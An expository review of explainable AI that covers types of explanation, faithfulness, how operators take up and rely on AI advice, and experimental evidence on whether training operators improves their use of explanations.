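# Training Operators to Understand AI Explanations, and Principles for How Explanations Should Be Used

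## What an AI explanation is and what using one involves

An AI explanation is information that accompanies an output of an artificial intelligence (AI) system and is meant to show why the system produced it. Image-reading software in a hospital may mark the part of a scan that most influenced a diagnosis. A bank's fraud detector may list the features of a payment that triggered an alert. Research on such information is called explainable AI, or XAI. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a review for the US military research agency DARPA, traces this research back to the rule-based programs of the 1970s and 1980s, which could describe their own goals and strategies. Systems that learn from data have no such rules to display, so explaining them requires additional methods.

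Explanations matter most when a person has to judge whether to accept an AI system's output before a decision is made. On average they have done little to improve such decisions, and how much they help depends a good deal on what the person knows and does.

### Kinds of explanation

In a hypothetical chemical plant, an AI system monitors a cooling pump through its sensors. One night it raises an alarm for probable bearing failure, with an instruction to shut the pump down. The explanation for the alarm could take several forms.

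A feature attribution gives each part of the input a score for its contribution to the output. For the pump, the scores might be vibration 0.6, bearing temperature 0.25 and motor current 0.1. For text or images, the scores usually appear as highlights or a heatmap. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes several ways to compute them. One is to delete or replace an input and record how much the output changes. Another, the Shapley method, estimates the difference an input makes when it is added to various combinations of the other inputs. Because each input is scored separately, a plain list of scores will not show, for example, that the system reacts only when high vibration occurs together with a normal flow rate.

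An explanation by similar examples shows other cases that the system treats as similar to the current one. The operator might see four earlier vibration records that ended in bearing failure, and must judge without help how closely they match the current record. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) used this kind of explanation with photographs of food in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*. They showed a plate whose fat content was in question beside four plates that a simulated AI had classed as similar. A plate of churros with chocolate appeared with pictures of sweet potato fries and barbecue sauce, which revealed that the AI had misidentified the food.

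A counterfactual explanation is a description of a change in the input that would have changed the output. For example, the alarm would not have sounded if the vibration reading had been below 4 millimetres per second. This is a fact about how the AI system responds to its input. Turning down the reading would silence the alarm without changing the condition of the bearing.

A confidence statement attaches a degree of certainty to the output, such as 87 per cent. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) counts displays of uncertainty among the usual kinds of explanation, although one could fairly object that a confidence statement gives no reason for the output. The number is most useful when it is calibrated, meaning that about 87 in a hundred alarms marked 87 per cent are real.

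Language models, the systems behind chatbots, can write reasons for their answers in sentences. This text may follow the answer as a justification, or come before it as step-by-step working, known as chain of thought. It can include knowledge that is not in the input, such as how bearings usually fail.

All of these are local explanations, meaning that each explains a single output. A global explanation describes the system as a whole. Operators are more likely to see one during onboarding, the training they get on a particular system before using it.

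### Faithful, correct and convincing

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the output. Correctness is whether its claims about the world are true, such as that the bearing is worn and that worn bearings vibrate like that. An explanation is convincing (researchers mostly say "plausible") if its reader finds it persuasive. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) treats plausibility as subject to the user's knowledge and biases.

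Each of these qualities can occur without the other two. Suppose that most of the failures in the pump system's training data happened at night, and that the alarm went off largely because it is three in the morning. An attribution that ranks the time of day first is faithful. It is also wrong about pumps, and no experienced operator would find it convincing, which is exactly why it is worth having. Now suppose a language model instead writes that the bearing is worn and that worn bearings vibrate. If the bearing is worn, this text is correct but unfaithful, since the time of day was the main trigger. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) makes the same point about explanations that reach the right conclusion by a route the model did not take. If the text were written in jargon the operator did not know, it would be unconvincing as well, and only correct. If the bearing is in fact sound, the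 original text is convincing but neither correct nor faithful.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, criticized researchers for confusing faithful explanations with persuasive ones. They thought a persuasive but unfaithful explanation might be the worst case for a judge who consults a prediction of reoffending and takes the stated reasons for the real ones. Written reasoning from language models has made this worry more pressing. *State over Tokens* (2025) gathers evidence that such text can omit factors that affected the answer, even when it reads like a derivation.

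An operator cannot tell whether an explanation matches the model's process by reading it closely. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone who could tell would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Specialists use indirect tests, such as deleting the highest-scoring inputs to see whether the output changes. Sun points out that even these tests are proxies, because nobody can observe the model's reasoning directly and compare it with the explanation.

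A useful explanation is not necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier whose heatmap marks random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this heatmap, because it looks sensible only when the classifier is right, but they would learn nothing true about how the classifier works.

### The operator

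The operator is the person who uses an AI system's output in their work and can accept, reject or override it. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) splits this role between an "operator", who gives the system inputs and receives its output, and an "executor", who makes the decision. The broader definition used here covers both. At a bank, a clerk may deal with the loan applicant while senior staff decide how the bank acts on the system's score. A judge who consults a risk score before deciding whether to grant bail may do both jobs.

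An operator has one case to deal with, often in a hurry, and needs to know whether the output is good enough to act on. Other people want different things from an explanation. Engineers want to improve the system, and can spend a week on one odd attribution if it leads them to a defect. Auditors look for breaches of a standard, often long after the event. A refused loan applicant wants to challenge the decision or find out what to change, and the lender may prefer that applicants not learn too much, in case they manipulate their scores.

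An explanation built for one group can leave another group's questions unanswered. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical hand-over, in which engineers deliver a ranked list of influential variables and believe they have given a transparent rationale. The list doesn't tell the decision-makers any of what they want to know, which is why one variable outranks another, what the prediction would be if they intervened, and whether they can trust the data under all operating conditions.

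### Uptake in five steps

Uptake is the process in which an operator notices an explanation, reads it, checks it, weighs it against their own knowledge, and acts. Suppose the pump alarm arrives with its three most influential sensor readings, vibration first, but the bearing is sound and a fitter left the vibration sensor loose when remounting it that afternoon.

An operator may not notice the explanation. If the three readings are behind a tab on a second screen while a dozen other alarms are sounding, the operator may see only "shut down" and respond from habit, however good the explanation is.

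Reading an explanation means interpreting it correctly. A score of 0.6 beside "vibration" means that the vibration measurement contributed heavily to the system's output. An operator can easily mistake the score for a 60 per cent chance of failure, or for a finding that vibration is damaging the pump, and may then check the wrong thing, however carefully.

Checking an explanation means comparing it with evidence from another source. The operator could look at a second vibration sensor, or walk over to the pump and listen. Without this step, the operator can mistake a loose bracket for a failing bearing. Some explanations are easy to check. Fok and Weld give the example of a system that reports that a maze has a way out and draws the path. A person can confirm the answer by tracing the line, without having to solve the maze. An attribution rarely lets the operator confirm the answer so directly.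 It directs the operator to the vibration sensor but doesn't show the state of the bearing.

Operators weigh an explanation against their mental model of the system, meaning their beliefs about how it behaves and where it fails. *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), a review of measurement methods, reports that such models are rarely complete or consistently correct. An operator who knows that the system has no access to the maintenance log, and who remembers that afternoon's repair, can discount an alarm. A colleague without that knowledge has little basis for questioning an explanation that presents a tidy list of readings. Operators can also make the opposite error and dismiss a real fault because the sensor has given trouble before. A bad reason does not prove that the output is wrong. Fok and Weld warn that an AI can be right for the wrong reason, just as it can be plausible and wrong.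 For example, an alarm based on readings from a loose sensor could still be correct if the bearing is also failing.

The operator then has to act, for example by keeping the pump running and sending someone to tighten the sensor. An operator who has reasoned well can still fail here. If site rules require a shutdown on every alarm, or the operator expects blame for overriding one, they stop the pump anyway.

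### Measuring uptake

Researchers mostly infer uptake from operators' decisions. The simplest measure is final accuracy, the share of cases the operator gets right with the system's help, but it leaves out a lot. In the constructed example below, three operators each handle the same 100 pump warnings. For each warning, the system advises either shutting down or continuing to run, only one of which is right. The advice is right 80 times.

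| Constructed example, 100 cases | Operator A | Operator B | Operator C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 72 | 64 | 80 |
| Right advice rejected (underreliance) | 8 | 16 | 0 |
| Wrong advice accepted (overreliance) | 8 | 16 | 20 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 12 | 4 | 0 |
| All advice accepted | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| Final accuracy | 84% | 68% | 80% |

Appropriate reliance means accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. A and B accept the same amount of advice, but A's final accuracy is 16 points higher. B accepts 80 per cent of both the right and the wrong advice, so B does not distinguish between them. C accepts everything and is still more accurate than B. One test for excessive reliance in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) is whether the acceptance rate is higher than the system's accuracy. This test identifies C's excessive reliance but not B's. *An Empirical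 Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of a system that is right two-thirds of the time and people who accept two-thirds of its advice. Their final accuracy can be anywhere between 33.3 and 100 per cent.

The table does not show how A came to accept wrong advice eight times. To find out, researchers record the operator's own judgement before the advice appears. Suppose that A's first judgement was wrong in 20 of the 80 cases with right advice, and that A switched to the system's answer in 12 of those 20. Suppose also that A's first judgement was right in 15 of the 20 cases with wrong advice, and that A kept it in 12 of those 15. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) introduced these two shares as measures called relative AI reliance (60 per cent for A) and relative self-reliance (80 per cent).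 A therefore gave way to wrong advice only three times. In the other five cases A had already made the same mistake alone, and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) cautions that reliance cannot be inferred from the result when the first judgement and the advice agree.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, also define reliance only over cases where the person and the system disagree. A had 35 such cases and sided with the system in 15, a reliance level of 43 per cent. Their framework compares this level with that of an ideally rational decision-maker who has the same information. It then measures separately the loss from following the system too often or too seldom and the loss from following it in the wrong cases. These losses may need different remedies. Telling operators how accurate the system is might correct how often they follow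 it, but to choose the right cases they need a reason to think about each one.

These counts depend partly on luck. Fok and Weld imagine two loan applications with identical details and identical advice, where one borrower defaults and the other repays. Judged by outcome, accepting the advice was appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, though nobody could have told the applications apart. They prefer to judge the operator's strategy by asking whether the operator followed the system when it was more likely than the operator to be right. This standard is fairer, but it requires estimating how accurate the operator and the system each are, which is harder than counting outcomes.

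Another measure tests the operator's mental model of the system. The researcher shows the operator new readings and asks what the system will output, preferably with a confidence rating and a reason, as *Measures for explainable AI* recommends. An operator who can predict the system's errors as well as its successes has presumably understood something about it. But the task makes people attend to the explanation, and Buçinca and colleagues object that they may not do so in real work. The task therefore can't test whether operators would notice the explanation on their own.

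Questionnaires asking operators whether they trust the system and like its explanations are cheaper than any of these methods, but they can mislead. In the 2020 food experiments, people making actual decisions recognised the simulated AI's errors better when the explanations gave similar examples, yet they preferred and trusted the explanations that listed ingredients. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies, most from 2023 to 2025, and likewise concluded that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily reveal appropriate reliance. Trust is a general attitude that can be high simply because the system tends to agree with the person, whereas appropriate reliance requires judging when to follow the system and when not to.

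Satisfaction has a similar weakness, since people can feel satisfied with an explanation while their understanding is patchy or mistaken. Trust scales can also give high scores for mistaken beliefs. One item in *Measures for explainable AI* is "I can count on it to be correct all the time." The pump system is wrong one time in five, so an operator who strongly agrees with that item has misunderstood the system but gets a high score for trust.

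## The argument that explanations are useless without trained users

An operator can lose the benefit of a good explanation by overlooking it, misreading it, failing to check it or giving it the wrong weight. One response is to say that explanations are useless to people who have not learned to use them. The argument has four premises:

1. An explanation improves a decision only through what the operator does with it.
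2. To use it well, the operator has to read it, check it and weigh it.
3. Untrained operators commonly fail to do this.
4. Nothing but training supplies the missing ability.

The argument's conclusion is that untrained operators gain nothing from explanations. "Training" here could mean onboarding on one system, practice with one kind of explanation, or general AI literacy, which is knowledge of how AI systems work and fail. Which meaning is intended matters because many of the people who misread explanations in the studies below had studied AI or worked with it.

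The strong form of the conclusion is that adding an explanation to the AI's advice does not make untrained operators more accurate than the advice alone. The weak form is that the gain in accuracy depends on the operator's skill, and skilled operators gain more. If an explanation raises the accuracy of untrained pump operators from 80 to 82 per cent and that of trained ones from 80 to 88, the strong form is false and the weak form is true.

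The strong claim would not follow even if all four premises were true, because premise 3 is only that untrained operators *commonly* fail. If one in five of them uses explanations well, untrained operators as a group still gain something.

### Whether operators need to read explanations closely

Premise 1 holds almost by definition for a single decision made with a finished system. The AI's output is the same with or without the explanation, so any difference in the operator's decision has to come from the operator. But engineers also use explanations. If a list of scores shows them that the pump system reacts to the time of day, they can correct the system, and operators then get better alarms without reading any explanations.

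Premise 2 is less secure, because people can do fairly well without reading closely. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe et al., 2025) analyses an online experiment in which 283 people predicted whether university students would finish their degrees or drop out. For each of 15 students, participants made a first prediction from a table of grades, credits, family background and debts, then a final one after seeing an AI system's suggestion. The suggestion was right for 11 of the 15 students. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw a feature attribution, shown as highlights in the table, a bar chart or written text.

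Participants spent less than five seconds on the explanations in 44.8 per cent of cases, although Spillner and colleagues had assumed they would read them. As a test, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer in one explanation, and 87 per cent of the participants who passed an ordinary attention check missed it. The researchers later thought they had hidden it too well, because it was in the easiest case of the set, where the AI's suggestion matched everyone's first choice and people had little reason to read on.

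People were right in 75.1 per cent of the final choices they made in under two seconds, and in 66.8 per cent of those that took over twenty. They probably decided faster on easier cases, so reading may still help, but they could get much of the benefit of the system at a glance. Their accuracy rose from 65.5 per cent before the suggestion to 72.3 per cent after it.

However, anyone who accepted every suggestion would have scored about 73 per cent. The participants gained from the AI's advice, but as a group they did no better than the advice itself. To do better, they would have had to identify the wrong suggestions, and a glance was not enough to do so. Premise 2 is therefore plausible if good use means telling right advice from wrong. But an operator who only wants to benefit from an accurate system can do so without any explanation.

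### What people do with explanations

A good deal of evidence supports premise 3. In the student experiment, people took only about half as long over their final choice when the AI's suggestion matched their own first choice. This is a sensible way to save effort, but it leaves mistakes shared by the operator and the system almost unexamined, because the operator has the least reason to look at the explanation when the two agree.

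Written explanations strongly influenced people with no experience of AI when the AI's suggestion differed from their first choice. These people switched to the AI's answer 76.7 per cent of the time when they had been wrong and the AI was right, and 73.3 per cent of the time when they had been right and the AI was wrong. The explanations barely helped them tell good advice from bad. Participants with AI experience who saw the same kind of explanation switched in 51.1 and 36.9 per cent of such cases, respectively. Spillner and colleagues report these rates descriptively and did not test the differences between the groups.

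Explanations may fail because people don't pay attention to them, and one remedy would be to make people read them. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) came close to doing this. Its 320 participants judged either whether a school student had passed a course or whether a person in census data earned more than a certain amount. They saw a prediction from the language model GPT-4o, and three-quarters of them also saw its written explanation, in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanation appeared word by word, and the answer buttons appeared only when it was complete. After each case, participants learned whether they had been right.

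None of the explanations produced a detectable change in accuracy. People followed the AI more often with a neutral explanation than with the prediction alone, but an exploratory analysis suggested that much of the increase came from cases where the prediction was wrong. The extremely persuasive texts did not increase reliance further, and people took longer to decide after reading them. Participants had time to read the explanations and got feedback on 20 cases, but they still did not use the explanations to find the AI's errors.

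General knowledge of AI does not reliably prevent misreading either. Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2021), in *The Who in Explainable AI*, compared 96 students on a university AI course with 53 online workers who had no background in AI. Both groups watched videos of three robots crossing a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to fetch food. All three robots made exactly the same moves, and only the explanations differed:

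- One robot gave reasons for its moves in everyday language.
- Another announced each move, such as "I will move right", without a reason.
- The last one displayed a row of unlabelled numbers.

The numbers were Q-values, estimates of the future reward each available move will bring. They show which move the robot rates highest, but not why. The numbers were unlabeled, so viewers could not directly tell which number belonged to which move.

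Many people in both groups trusted these numbers more than they should have. The students ranked the robot with the numbers as more intelligent than the one that announced its moves, even though they found it harder to understand. Many of them assumed that the numbers came from a sound method and that an engineer could use them to find faults. A few worked out what the numbers meant. Some of the people without an AI background took their own failure to understand the numbers as a sign of the robot's intelligence, but as a group they had more confidence in the robot that simply announced its moves. The students did not share that preference, and their education seems to have made them easier to impress with numbers.

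The experiment measured participants' impressions without asking them to accept or reject a decision, and the two groups may have differed in more than their knowledge of AI. But data scientists, who build and test models for a living, had similar trouble with real tools. For *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists at work and surveyed another 197. One tool computed Shapley attributions. The other displayed generalized additive models, which add up separate contributions from the inputs to make a prediction, so a user can plot each contribution as a curve. The data scientists tended to over-trust and misuse both tools, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed.

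These two studies are several years old, but the 2025 experiment with students' records found a similar pattern. When their first choice was right and the AI was wrong, people with AI experience switched to its answer 32.3 per cent of the time, against 40.2 per cent for those without. When the AI was right and they were wrong, the figures were 47.1 and 51.0 per cent. People with experience were more sceptical of all the advice, and only slightly better at telling right advice from wrong. Premise 3 is true of many untrained people, but also of many who would count as trained on a loose definition.

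### Wrong explanations for right advice

An operator also has to notice when the explanation itself is wrong. *Don't be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when a wrong explanation accompanies correct advice. In the study, 160 people classified photographs of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. One group worked alone. The other three received the right answer from GPT-4o, either by itself, with a correct explanation, or with an explanation that did not fit the answer. Everyone could press a button to see the main characteristics of each style, so those given an explanation could check it. After 12 buildings, participants classified six more without help and then described the three styles in their own words.

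| Group (40 people each) | Accuracy, first 12 buildings | Accuracy, last 6 buildings, no help | Score for describing the styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| Right answer only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Right answer, correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Right answer, incorrect explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

Spitzer and colleagues call this a misinformation effect and conclude that incorrect explanations damage people's later ability to do the task. The results support a narrower conclusion. Two differences remain statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. People with incorrect explanations were less accurate on the first 12 buildings than people with correct ones, and they described the styles worse than people who had received only the answer. The nine-point gap on the last six buildings is not significant after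 the correction. On those buildings, the group with incorrect explanations still scored higher than the group that never had help.

The damage was therefore mostly to what people believed about architecture. It reduced their accuracy only slightly at the time, because the advice was always right and they mostly followed it. In real work this kind of harm would be hard to detect, because a supervisor who looked only at the decisions would see good results while the staff picked up false ideas about the job.

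### How large the gain is on average

If many people skip, misread or fail to check explanations, the average gain from explanations should be small. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 33 studies from 27 articles to measure that gain. All of them involved classification tasks and compared separate groups of people. To compare results across different tasks, Haag used standardized mean differences, which divide the gap between two groups' average scores by the spread (the standard deviation) of individual scores.

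People who had both AI advice and explanations did much better than people who worked alone. The difference was 0.52 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76; 4,589 participants), but it combines the effect of the explanations with the effect of the advice. The comparison with people who had AI advice alone isolates the effect of the explanations, and that difference was 0.09 (interval 0.01 to 0.16; 7,706 participants).

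If individual scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.09 means that about 54 per cent of people with explanations would score above the average person with advice alone, compared with 50 per cent if explanations brought no gain. About 70 per cent would score above the average unaided person.

Even the small gain may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study for its risk of bias, for example from unclear randomization or selective reporting. The gain was 0.28 in high-risk studies and 0.05 in low-risk studies, where it was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Without the high-risk studies, the overall gain fell to 0.07, and its interval included zero. The gain did not differ significantly between kinds of explanation. It was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, but the last two estimates are imprecise.

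These results are consistent with premise 3 but do not prove it. Lack of skill would produce a small average gain, but so would poor explanations, or tasks whose answers even an expert could not check. Haag could not compare people by AI literacy because most studies did not report it. An average near zero can also hide gains for some operators and losses for others. Haag also excluded studies in which people saw explanations only after finishing a task, as preparation for the next one, so the figures do not cover explanations used for teaching.

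Clinicians are experts in their task, whether or not they know much about AI. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of AI results on medical images. Among the studies that measured each outcome directly, 25 of 33 reported better understanding, 24 of 33 more trust, and 23 of 34 better decisions.

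That looks far more favourable than Haag's average, but the evidence is weak. About two-thirds of the studies involved ten clinicians or fewer, and Ud Din and colleagues rated about 60 per cent of all 51 studies as at high risk of bias. Some of the positive results also include the effect of the AI's advice. In one of the sounder studies, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5 per cent accuracy on their own, 87.7 per cent with AI predictions, and 88.5 per cent when they also had explanations. The last increase was not significant.

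Only six studies directly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from accepting wrong AI output. Two found that explanations helped, two found that they made the problem worse, one had mixed results and one found no effect. Clinicians often like explanations and find them clear, but there is little evidence that explanations help them catch more errors, and even trained physicians can follow wrong advice.

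### Ways to help untrained operators

Premise 4 is the easiest to refute because one case in which untrained people benefit from an explanation is enough. Fok and Weld proposed in 2023 that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer. If they are right, operators often lack an easy way to check the answer, which a designer can provide. For example, if an AI draws its route through a maze, people can check it without training by tracing the line.

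*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) tested a similar idea with actual mazes. In five experiments with 731 people, a simulated AI suggested which exit a maze led to. The researchers argued that people decide whether to engage with an explanation by weighing the effort against the benefit. When the mazes were hard, tracing the path in the explanation took much less work than solving the maze, and people with explanations accepted fewer wrong answers. Harder explanations weakened this effect. Paying people more for correct answers also reduced overreliance. These results suggest that some people who ignore explanations are able to use them but have decided it isn't worth the effort.

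Explanations also produced a large gain in a more recent experiment, on problems that are harder to check than a maze. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 80 people logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Everyone saw answers from ChatGPT-5, and the researchers chose the questions so that 60 per cent of its answers were right. The procedure did not teach participants how to read explanations. People who saw only the AI's answers scored 48.5 per cent, while those who also saw its written explanations scored 72.5 per cent, well above the AI's own accuracy. The second group accepted more of the right answers (89.2 against 62.5 per cent) and corrected more of the wrong ones (47.5 against 27.5 per cent).

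Each group had only 20 people, and even the best group missed more than half of the AI's errors. Still, a 24-point gain is hard to reconcile with the strong claim. Explanations written by human experts did less well, at 55.5 per cent, so an explanation's wording or content seems to matter as well as its presence.

The same research team found no such benefit for visual puzzles in which a person chooses the missing panel of a pattern. In one experiment, 27 people scored 37.0 per cent on their own, 49.8 per cent after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8 per cent after also seeing an explanation. The explanation raised their confidence but not their scores. A second experiment with 100 people also found no significant advantage for written explanations, heatmaps or probabilities over the answer alone.

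The difference is probably because readers can compare a written argument with the written question one step at a time. It may be much harder to match a heatmap or a verbal account of a visual pattern to the puzzle. This is an interpretation, since the two sets of experiments also used different AI models.

By the same reasoning, there is a limit to what training can do. Fok and Weld argue that most tasks do not allow easy verification, whatever kind of explanation the system provides. In the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, an explanation could point to a student's study time or absences, but participants could not tell for certain from the screen whether the student had passed. Being better at reading explanations would not have changed that. An operator might instead learn from experience which kinds of student the system tends to get wrong, but could learn this without seeing any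 explanations.

Training users with tutorials has raised accuracy in some experiments, but designers can also change how users encounter the explanation. In the review of medical imaging, the two studies with positive safety results both used systems built to discourage automatic acceptance. One added deliberate friction to the decision, and the other presented contrasting explanations.

### Faults in the explanation

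Under this argument, the fault lies with the operator, but some of it may lie with the explanation. If a heatmap marks the wrong part of the input, an operator who reads it carefully may do worse than one who ignores it. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, separated the two possible causes by controlling exactly how accurate the explanations were.

The researchers showed 200 people wavy line charts that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. Each chart contained an added peak or valley that decided its class, but random peaks and valleys of similar size made it hard to find. A heatmap marked where to look, and participants had to judge for themselves whether the line there went up or down. In the most accurate condition, the heatmap was centred on the deciding region. In the others, the researchers shifted it so that only 85, 70 or 55 per cent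 of it overlapped that region. Participants practised on 20 charts with feedback, then predicted the AI's classification of 20 more without feedback.

On average, people predicted 69.0 per cent of the classifications correctly with fully accurate heatmaps, 62.5 per cent at 85 per cent overlap, 54.4 per cent at 70 and 52.5 per cent at 55. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The drop at 70 per cent overlap was clear, but the smaller drop at 85 per cent could have been due to chance.

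Among the people shown fully accurate heatmaps, some did very well and others stayed near chance, although all had received the same practice. Only 14 of the 51 people in this group could name the pattern that decided the class, and the heatmaps helped only those who worked out how to use them. Poor heatmaps limited everyone, and nobody scored above 75 per cent when the overlap was 70 per cent or less.

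This supports the weak claim, but only if the explanation is accurate enough for skill to make a difference. It also shows why operators can't be expected to make up for a bad explanation. The heatmaps looked alike in all four conditions, so participants had no visible sign that theirs was in the wrong place. However, participants did not have to accept or reject advice, and people who can predict an AI's output may still miss its mistakes.

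### Predictability and teamwork

In *Explainable AI in the military domain*, the philosopher Wood (2024) questions whether operators need explanations. Wood argues that explanations mainly serve the engineers who design AI systems and the troubleshooters who investigate unexpected behaviour. Soldiers who use the systems must instead be able to predict what a system will do in the situation where they plan to use it.

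Wood starts with weapons that can select and attack targets without human intervention but contain little or no AI. An anti-radiation missile, for example, homes in on radio signals typical of radar stations. A soldier who knows when the missile works and when it doesn't can use it responsibly without being able to explain why it selected each target. Wood accepts that knowing why a weapon behaves as it does might help soldiers learn its limits faster. But he thinks ordinary weapons training can teach those limits without teaching every soldier to design or repair the weapon.

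For more complex systems whose workings people cannot follow, Wood compares AI to animals in combat roles. A dog handler cannot fully explain why the dog does what it does, but relies on training and long experience with the animal to anticipate and respond to its behaviour. Wood argues that a soldier can likewise work responsibly with an AI system as part of a close and practised team, without a full explanation of its behaviour. He also warns that explanations could undermine such teams by giving people the impression that an explainable system is less likely to make mistakes.

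Wood calls for a great deal of training, but in how the system behaves. If he is right, the weak claim may not hold at every level of skill. An operator who already knows exactly where the pump system fails may learn less from its explanations than a careful beginner does.

The comparison with animals is limited because a handler usually works with one animal for a long time, and people have centuries of experience with dogs. An AI system can face a situation unlike anything its operators have seen, and that is when their sense of what it will do is least reliable. A sign that the system is reacting to the wrong thing could then be a valuable warning, if the operator has time to look at it. Operators may not have that time in combat, so Wood's view is stronger for weapons than for loan applications or medical scans. His argument is also philosophical, and he doesn't measure how operators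 perform with and without explanations.

### The strong claim, the weak claim and harm

The strong claim is false in general. Untrained people benefited from explanations for mazes and logic questions, which made the answers easier to check. The claim is closer to true for feature attributions in tasks that offer no way to check the answer, because the average gain there is so small that an operator might not notice losing it.

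The weak claim, that training makes explanations more useful, is better supported, but the evidence for it is mostly indirect. A proper test would compare trained and untrained operators, each with and without explanations. If training raises accuracy equally with and without explanations, it has improved the operators' general judgement but has not made the explanations more useful. Comparing people with and without an AI background is a poor substitute, since that background often does not include the relevant skills. A student who can define a Q-value may still not know what a particular display leaves out, or where to find independent evidence about the case.

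Explanations can also be worse than useless to untrained users. In the student experiment, people new to AI who read a written explanation gave up right answers almost as readily as wrong ones. Someone who behaves like this will make better decisions on average if the AI is right more often when the two disagree, but will still miss most of its errors. If the person is right more often, the explanation makes their decisions worse. A more accurate system reduces the average harm, but the operator is there to catch the errors that remain.

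An organisation can leave a useless explanation on the screen, where it takes up only a little space and a few seconds of attention. But if untrained operators make more mistakes with an explanation than with the advice alone, the explanation is harmful, and the organisation has a reason to withhold or redesign it, at least until it can show that training removes the harm.

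## Training operators to read explanations

The most direct training teaches operators what an explanation means. For a feature attribution, this includes what the markings mean, such as which colour counts towards an output and which counts against it, and why a model would respond to the marked feature. The markings take little time to learn, but understanding why the model responds to a feature can be much harder, because models pick up patterns that few people would guess.

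### Why "Chicago" suggests a fake review

Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, trained people to read highlights on hotel reviews. They used 1,600 reviews of 20 Chicago hotels. Half were genuine and came from TripAdvisor, and online workers wrote the other half about imagined stays. A model learned to tell the two kinds apart by their words alone. Its explanation coloured the ten most influential words in a review, red for those it associated with fake reviews and green for genuine ones.

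One of the red words was "Chicago". The attribution is accurate, since the word does push the model towards "fake", but it makes little sense to an untrained reader because anyone who stayed at a Chicago hotel might mention Chicago. The word is probably linked to fake reviews because people who imagine a stay tend to name the city, while people who were there name more specific places. The display shows only a coloured word, so a reader would have to work this out alone.

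Highlights are easier to understand when a model copies human judgement. If a model has learned to recognise dogs from pictures that people labelled, anyone can see whether the heatmap covers the dog. The review model instead learned from whether the writer had stayed at the hotel, which readers can't see. Lai and colleagues call this "discovering", and call copying human judgement "emulating". People need more help with discovering tasks, but they have less knowledge for interpreting that help.

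### How the tutorials chose their examples

One tutorial listed six guidelines drawn from research papers. For example, fake reviews use more superlatives and more often mention things outside the hotel, such as a husband or a vacation, while genuine reviews use more words about physical space, such as "small" and "bathroom".

Other tutorials used ten example reviews. For each one, the learner decided whether it was fake, then saw the right answer, the model's answer and the coloured words. Ten reviews can cover only a few of the model's patterns, so the researchers compared three ways of choosing the reviews.

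The simplest was to pick reviews at random. Another, a method called SP-LIME, picked a set that covered as many important words as possible. Let Wᵢⱼ be the size of the score for word j in review i, or zero if the word is not among the ten highlighted there. The overall importance of the word is then

Iⱼ = √(Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ)

and the method looks for the set S of at most ten reviews with the largest total

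Σⱼ cⱼ(S) · Iⱼ

where cⱼ(S) is 1 if at least one review in S highlights word j, and 0 otherwise. Each word therefore counts once, however often it appears. Suppose "Chicago" has an importance of 5, "my" 3 and "location" 2. Two reviews that both highlight "Chicago" and "my" score 8 together. If one of them is swapped for a review that highlights "location", the pair scores 10. Checking every possible set would take too long, so a program adds one review at a time, always the one that raises the total most. This shortcut is certain to reach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best possible total.

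The last method borrows spaced repetition from education research, which has found that people remember material better when they see it again after a gap. It changes only cⱼ(S), so that a word counts only if it appears in two examples at least three places apart, such as the second and the fifth.

### What the tutorials achieved

Tutorials alone helped only a little. Lai and colleagues first had 480 people each judge 20 new reviews without highlights or other help. One group of 80 had no training. The other five groups had the guidelines, one of the three sets of examples, or the guidelines together with spaced examples. Accuracy after the tutorials was about 60 per cent, compared with about 50 for guessing and 86.3 for the model. Only the groups given the guidelines alone or the random examples did significantly better than the untrained group, so carefully selecting examples brought no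 detectable benefit. About 90 per cent of the people given both guidelines and spaced examples called their tutorial useful, although they did not do significantly better than the untrained group.

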